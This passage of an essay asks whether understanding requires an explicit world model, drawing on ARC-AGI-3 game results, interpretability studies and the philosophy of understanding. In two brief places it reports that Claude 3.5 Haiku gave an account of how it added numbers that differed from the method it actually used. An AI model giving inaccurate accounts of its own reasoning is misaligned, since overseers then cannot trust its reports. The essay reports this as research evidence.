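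The very low score at release also does not show that models could not discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, cleared every level of the text versions, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions could not preserve some of their spatial logic. Even so, reading the grid was probably a large part of the difficulty.

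The foundation had argued against this explanation. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent when it used a history-management system built at Duke University. This suggested that the model could perceive the grid well enough. However, the system let the model run Python code on past frames, which may have helped it interpret the grid.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. Relying on another outlet's reporting, it mentions user complaints that the model repeats steps in long tasks, and says that its score on a coding index is the same as its predecessor's. User complaints are weak evidence, but these concern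 the kind of open-ended work that the games leave out.

### Levels won with the wrong theory

Transcripts of play show more than scores do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that both scored below half a percent. The foundation wrote out a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in ordinary tests, so its transcripts come from separate runs in which it was asked to explain itself more fully.

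The most common failure was to learn what an action did without fitting it into a model of the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth step and the key that dipped or poured paint by its sixth. It never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target. It had learned pieces of the game's dynamics but could not use them to reach a goal.

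In another game, ka59, the player has to bring two characters to two outlined targets. Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but the mistake did not matter on the first level, which it solved in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus, now confident in its theory, kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. Judged by success rate, the first level would count as evidence that Opus understood the game.

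Opus tended to settle on a false theory and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. Both kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study that recorded people thinking aloud as they played the ARC-AGI-3 games, found that both people and language models used analogies and tested hypotheses, but that people more often explored without any particular hypothesis. Reasoning by analogy is therefore not a flaw in itself, but the models were wrong to hold on to an analogy when the game contradicted it.

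### Notes, code and hidden reasoning

A score also does not show where a successful system stores its model of the game. If the system's weights stay fixed during play, as they normally do, they can supply general knowledge about objects and games but not the rules of a new game. The system must get those rules from its record of play, and the form of that record depends on the set-up.

In the standard set-up, Astra wrote its model down in notes, which recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One entry describes the game's state by giving the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. Others record what each control does, which is closer to dynamics. This makes the model reportable, but a written account can differ from what a network computes, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained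 how it added numbers. The notes alone therefore don't prove that Astra used them to choose its moves.

The best scores came from the set-up that used the provider's context management. Much of the record from those runs is hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so this set-up provides the least evidence about the model behind the scores.

A third set-up, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and another that modelled moving patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs are very nearly a separate model in the first sense of "explicit", except that Astra, rather than a designer, built it during play. *Schema* (2026) turns the same idea into a method in which an agent learns an unfamiliar environment by writing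 a program that describes it.

These results count against the view that designers must build a separate world model before a system can learn new rules efficiently. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's broader claim that intelligent action needs a model, since Astra made its own when it had the tools. LeCun could also reply that a small deterministic grid is much easier to describe in symbols than a kitchen or a busy road. Sutton's complaint still partly applies. Astra predicted what would happen and corrected itself when it was wrong, but it stored what it learned in notes and programs, and nothing suggests that playing changed its network.

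Notes and programs are much easier to edit than activations. An experimenter could reverse one rule in Astra's notes, or change a patrol's path in its program, and see whether Astra's next moves suit the altered game. ARC Prize reports no such test, so there is evidence that Astra can report its models but only indirect evidence that it uses them.

### Testing the model directly

ARC-AGI-3 infers what a system has learned from whether it wins. WorldTest, which Archana Warrier and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks about the learned model more directly. The player first explores an environment with no goal and no reward, much as Tolman's rats explored a maze without food. Only afterwards does it face a test, in a related but altered environment. The researchers built 43 small grid worlds with three kinds of test:

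- Prediction: the player sees a sequence of events with part of it hidden and must work out what the hidden part contains.
- Planning: the player must bring about a given state.
- Change detection: one rule of the environment changes, and the player must notice that it has.

A single winning routine would be of little use in the first and third tests. In ka59, for example, asking what a click on an empty square would do would probably have exposed the mistaken theory of the click immediately. WorldTest does not depend on how the player stores its model, so people and machines can take the same test, but the test cannot show where the model is stored.

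The 517 human participants did better than three frontier models of the time, and more computation helped the models in only some environments. Those models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the comparison does not describe current systems. Repeating it with Astra or its rivals would show whether systems that now win these games can also predict what happens in them.

### What evaluators should report

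Every published score should come with the exact set-up, including what the system could remember between turns and whether it could run code. ARC Prize now plans to label results from its two set-ups and report them separately, a change that Astra's results support. Evaluators should also report the share of levels a system completes separately from the number of actions it needs, because the combined score doesn't show whether a system learns slowly or not at all. They should report the cost of computation as well. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

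Evaluators could add prediction tests to the existing games with little extra work. After each level, they could ask the system what several actions would do, including actions it had no reason to take, and report the accuracy of its predictions alongside its score. They could then change one rule without warning and count how many actions the system takes to adapt. A system that has learned only a winning routine should do badly on both tests.

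They should also publish the notes and programs that a system writes, and report how editing or deleting them affects its play. If a system still plays a private game well after its record of that game is erased, it may have seen a very similar game in training. Companies could help settle this by disclosing whether they trained their models on such games.

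## Does understanding require an explicit model?

Erasing or editing a system's notes can show whether it uses a model of a game, but not whether it needs one to understand the game, because that depends on what understanding is. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended at least four accounts of understanding.

| Answer | What understanding requires | Sense in which the model is explicit |
|---|---|---|
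| No internal model | Acting well in varied and changing situations | None |
| A model the system exploits | Internal structure that matches the environment and helps the system succeed because it matches | Causally used |
| A compact model | Structure that is also abstract and causal, so that new questions are cheap to answer | Kirsh's sense: usable without much further computation |
| A model available to the system | The ability to reason with the model or, in a stricter version, to state it | Reportable, in the stricter version |

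A system could meet any of these requirements without a separate model, so none of them settles LeCun's claim about how engineers should build machines.

### Robots that use the world as their own model

Many early mobile robots used most of their computing power trying to combine sensor readings into one coherent map. If one sensor indicated that an object was approaching and another that it was moving away, the robot had to resolve the conflict before it could act. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots without such a map. He argued in 1991 that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing again whenever it needs information.

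Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered through offices and collected drinks cans. One part of its control system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert carried on as though it had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan would first have had to detect that the plan was out of date. The best argument for Brooks's approach is that a stored model takes effort to maintain and can be wrong, whereas a robot that senses the world directly can respond to its current state.

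In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) reached a related conclusion by arguing against what he called intellectualism, the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule or fact and then applying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that calculating and following a recipe or a map are themselves skills that people learn through practice and can do well or badly. If doing something well always required considering a rule first, then considering that rule well would require another rule, and nobody could ever start. Ryle imagined a chess player who memorises every maxim a stronger player can teach him and still plays stupidly, much like the language models that defined concepts correctly but misapplied them.

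Jason Stanley, at first with Timothy Williamson, argued against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and accused him of attacking a straw man (Kremer, 2017, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*). On Stanley and Williamson's view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to do it, even if they can't describe that way.

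Ryle's argument shows that a system can't need a further rule every time it uses a model, but it doesn't rule out internal models of the kind researchers have found in networks. Othello-GPT doesn't need a further rule, because it uses its representation of the board directly to calculate the next move. Ryle wasn't defending habit, either. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he contrasted habits, in which each performance copies the one before, with intelligent practice, in which people learn from each performance and change the next.

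Tasks that need foresight are the hardest case for Brooks. Sensing again works if the relevant fact can be sensed and a mistake can be undone. In Sokoban, a player who pushes a box into a corner to see what happens cannot get it out again and loses. Brooks's laboratory met a milder version of the problem when Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that could return to places it had visited. Toto stored each landmark as a small unit of its control program, linked to the units for neighbouring landmarks. When the robot had to go to a landmark, that landmark's unit sent a signal along the links, and the robot followed the signal back, much as the Sokoban network extends a route from a target. Toto therefore had a map, spread across these units rather than stored centrally for another component to read.

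Editing the Sokoban network's representation of squares it has yet to reach changes where it goes, which counts against the view that no task needs an internal model. Someone who sympathises with Brooks can reply that most everyday activity is more like collecting cans than like Sokoban, which may well be true. A follower of Ryle can go further and say that understanding is the ability to act well, whatever produces that ability. On this view, only failures of behaviour, such as getting lost after a detour, could count against the claim that a network understands, and discoveries about its activations could not. But a follower of Ryle then has to explain why Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply, would not understand what it says.

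### Structure that matches the world and gets used

A street map is useful because the relations between its lines mirror the relations between the streets. Philosophers call this an isomorphism or structural correspondence. A representation need not share any physical property with what it represents. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the strength of the connection between two cells can represent how close their places are.

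Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that a correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and one could pair them with objects so that the colour differences match a relation between the objects. But the colours represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

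Williams turns this into two tests. The system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match what they supposedly represent. The second test rules out another kind of accident. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches flies.

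One match found in the Othello network falls far short of this standard. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) projected each square's linear-probe direction onto a plane and found that neighbouring squares lay next to each other, in rough rows and columns. They did not test whether the network relies on this layout. Kenneth Li and his co-authors had seen a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random transformations of the move list, so the method itself may produce part of the pattern. The edits to individual squares are much better evidence.

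The best argument for requiring a match that the system exploits is that such a match explains both success and failure. A driver whose mental map lacks one street will do well until a journey depends on that street. The match can be implicit, since neither an outsider nor the system itself has to be able to read it off. Beckmann and colleagues judged that the taxi network's map meets these conditions.

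### Words for places or the places themselves

Language models trained only on text are harder to judge. A model's activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours, but so do the patterns in how people use those words. The model may be relying on the match between its activations and word use, in which case the match with the colours is a side effect.

Williams finds some evidence that models respond to the internal relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models that answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models seemed to add a list of numbers to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was about to name China produced "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and in many others it only raised the correct capital's ranking.

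This leaves open whether the relation concerns cities or words. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, though it would correctly predict what people write. Williams argues that whether this counts as success depends on what training rewarded. Training on next-word prediction rewards the probable continuation, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty can reward a true answer because it is true, which puts more pressure on a model to develop structure that matches the world.

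Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model exploits facts about the world or facts about language. In English text, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics. If the second change improved performance more, the model would be exploiting facts about language. Performance would mean predicting text well for a model trained only to predict text, and giving true and appropriate answers for one trained on human ratings.

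The closest existing study, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, moved the activations for city names towards or away from their true coordinates. Moving them away made two models considerably worse at naming the country a city is in. But the study made no comparison with word statistics, and it scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that a language model could represent the world in this way, but that nobody has yet shown that one does.

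The hardest case for this requirement is a system that meets it without seeming to understand its environment. A plant's internal clock runs through a cycle that matches day and night, and the plant uses it to prepare for sunrise, but few people would say that the plant understands the day. Shea and Williams can accept this because their accounts are of representation, not understanding. Someone who wants to use their condition as a test of understanding could reply that the clock tracks a single quantity for a few fixed purposes, and that understanding requires richer structure with more varied uses.

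If an agent coped with new goals and altered surroundings even though no structure inside it both matched the environment and affected its success, that would count against the claim that understanding requires an explicit model. But it would be hard to prove that an agent has no such structure. Researchers who probed the Othello network for black and white discs, for example, nearly missed a simple representation because they had picked the wrong categories.

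### An orrery and Ptolemy's epicycles

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) associates human understanding with models that are compressed, capture causes, and can be run to produce predictions. Her examples of what goes wrong without such models include a network that learned to label skin lesions as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed rulers beside malignant lesions. She also cites a program that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved its paddle by a few pixels.

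Mitchell compares models on a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which ranks them by the questions they make easy to answer.

| Model of the solar system | A question it answers | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question stored in it | Any other question |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? |
| Orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) | Where will Mercury be relative to Earth tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5 percent heavier? |
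| Simulator based on gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5 percent heavier? | Questions about details it leaves out |

On this scale, a map is enough to meet Li and colleagues' definition, which covers only state. Mitchell places language models' sense of geography at the level of a map. She considers their ability to track who is doing what in a story more like an orrery, and she knew of little evidence that they have anything like a detailed simulator.

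In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell writes that the original nonlinear probes of the Othello network did not impress her, because such a probe might have worked out the board for itself. The linear probes did impress her, especially after she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. According to a later report, the network computes the board with many local rules. If that is right, Mitchell writes, the network resembles Ptolemy's astronomy more than an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Ptolemy had each planet travel around a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger one. With enough adjustment the circles gave good predictions, but they were cumbersome and did not explain why planets move.

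The network needs its many rules only to compute the state of the board, and can then use that state directly, which weakens Mitchell's claim that its model is not easy to use. Her claim that the rules are not abstract is stronger, since each rule covers only a few squares. Her test, whether the network can adapt to a ten-by-ten board, would be hard to run fairly because the network's vocabulary doesn't include the extra squares.

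"Causal" also has two meanings here. Mitchell accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal in the sense that it affects the output. The word can also mean that the network represents what causes what in the game, and the best evidence that it does is its signal for flipped discs.

### A network that found a compact rule

The strongest argument for compactness is that a short procedure covers cases the learner has never met. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

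Inside, the researchers found a method based on rotation. The network treats each number as an angle and combines two angles with formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to be added and the sum runs over five values of k. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes every term equal to 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 gets 0.998, which is almost as good. With a larger k, such as 40, it gets −0.61. Adding the terms therefore leaves one clear winner. The same few operations cover all 12,769 possible sums, and they need no separate step to wrap the total around.

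The network made this change only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simple solutions. This fits Mitchell's guess that people form abstract models because they have limited memory, speed and energy. She suspects that machines with room for enormous numbers of narrow rules may need similar constraints before they form such models too.

People also rely on narrow rules, as Mitchell acknowledges, and this is the hardest case for her criteria. If understanding required a compact causal model, people would understand much less than they suppose. Beckmann and Queloz offer a way out by distinguishing three kinds of understanding that build on one another:

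- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things in facts, and can keep those facts up to date. They credit the Othello network with this.
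- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them, as in the addition network.

On this account, the Othello network can understand the state of the board without understanding the principle of captures. This seems a better description than a simple yes or no, but it means Mitchell is partly right, because the network lacks the kind of understanding she asked for.

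Beckmann and Queloz also find that compact procedures and shallow rules operate side by side in language models and sometimes compete. Some models contain a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but when the premises are absurd, other mechanisms can outweigh it and make the model less likely to accept a valid argument. People make the same mistake, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They conclude that broad success justifies less trust in a model than in a person, because a model's success doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

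The case for compactness would weaken if a large collection of narrow rules proved as reliable in unfamiliar situations as a short general procedure. So far, the evidence mostly suggests that such collections are less reliable. The chess network trained on human games, for example, failed far more often after strange openings. But nobody has traced how the best current systems adapt to new games, and they may use many narrow rules to do it.

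### Reasons, and rules that people can't state

Many philosophers describe understanding as grasping how things are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, describes these connections as explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. According to Alison Hills, grasping why something is so involves several abilities, including following another person's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition network shows the inferential abilities associated with grasping, because it answers new sums correctly. But the network can't follow or give explanations, so it satisfies only part of Hills's account.

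The best argument for requiring a model the system can reason with, as well as act on, is that such a model can be put to new uses. A driver might follow an internal map to the tunnel when the bridge closes. If she can also reason with the map, she can tell the council which districts an ambulance couldn't reach, and someone who disagrees can point out the street she forgot. By contrast, the language models that learned a hidden grid could continue a walk through it but mostly failed to apply its layout to a new rule.

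Grammar is the hardest case. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and reject "a red big bus", but few could state the rule. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber showed that adults can acquire such knowledge in a laboratory, a process he called implicit learning. He asked participants to memorise strings of letters without telling them that rules had generated the strings. A simpler set of rules than Reber's might require every string to begin with T, continue with any number of Ps and end in TS, which would allow TPTS and TPPTS but not TPST. He then told participants that there were rules and asked them to judge which new strings followed them. They did much better than chance but could not say what the rules were.

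Later work cast doubt on how much of the grammar participants had learned and how implicit their knowledge was. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had participants mark the part of each string that made it seem right or wrong, and these marks accounted well for their judgments. In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau found that knowing which pairs of letters occur together could explain much of the performance. Participants may therefore have learned a bag of heuristics, some of which they could report. However, Reber had found in 1969 that changing the letters while keeping the grammar made memorising only a little harder, which knowledge of particular pairs does not easily explain.

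A defender of the strict requirement can say that these people know how to use a grammar without understanding it, and that linguists are the ones trying to understand it. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes understanding rare, even among highly skilled people. The weaker requirement, that a system can reason with its model even if it can't describe that model, fits the case of grammar better. Speakers can't recite the rule about adjectives, but they can use their sense of what sounds wrong to correct a child or imitate a foreigner's mistakes.

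Being able to state a model is not enough, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used. Meeting the "available to the system" requirement, or any of the others, would not show that a system has experiences, even though the phrase may sound like a description of consciousness.

A system that flexibly answered unfamiliar questions using information it could apply to only one task would be evidence against the weaker requirement. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing verbalizable representations ruined the model's reasoning with unstated steps but left its grammar judgments intact. This fits the idea that flexible reasoning needs widely available information, while a skill like grammar does not. However, the result comes from one method applied to one family of models.
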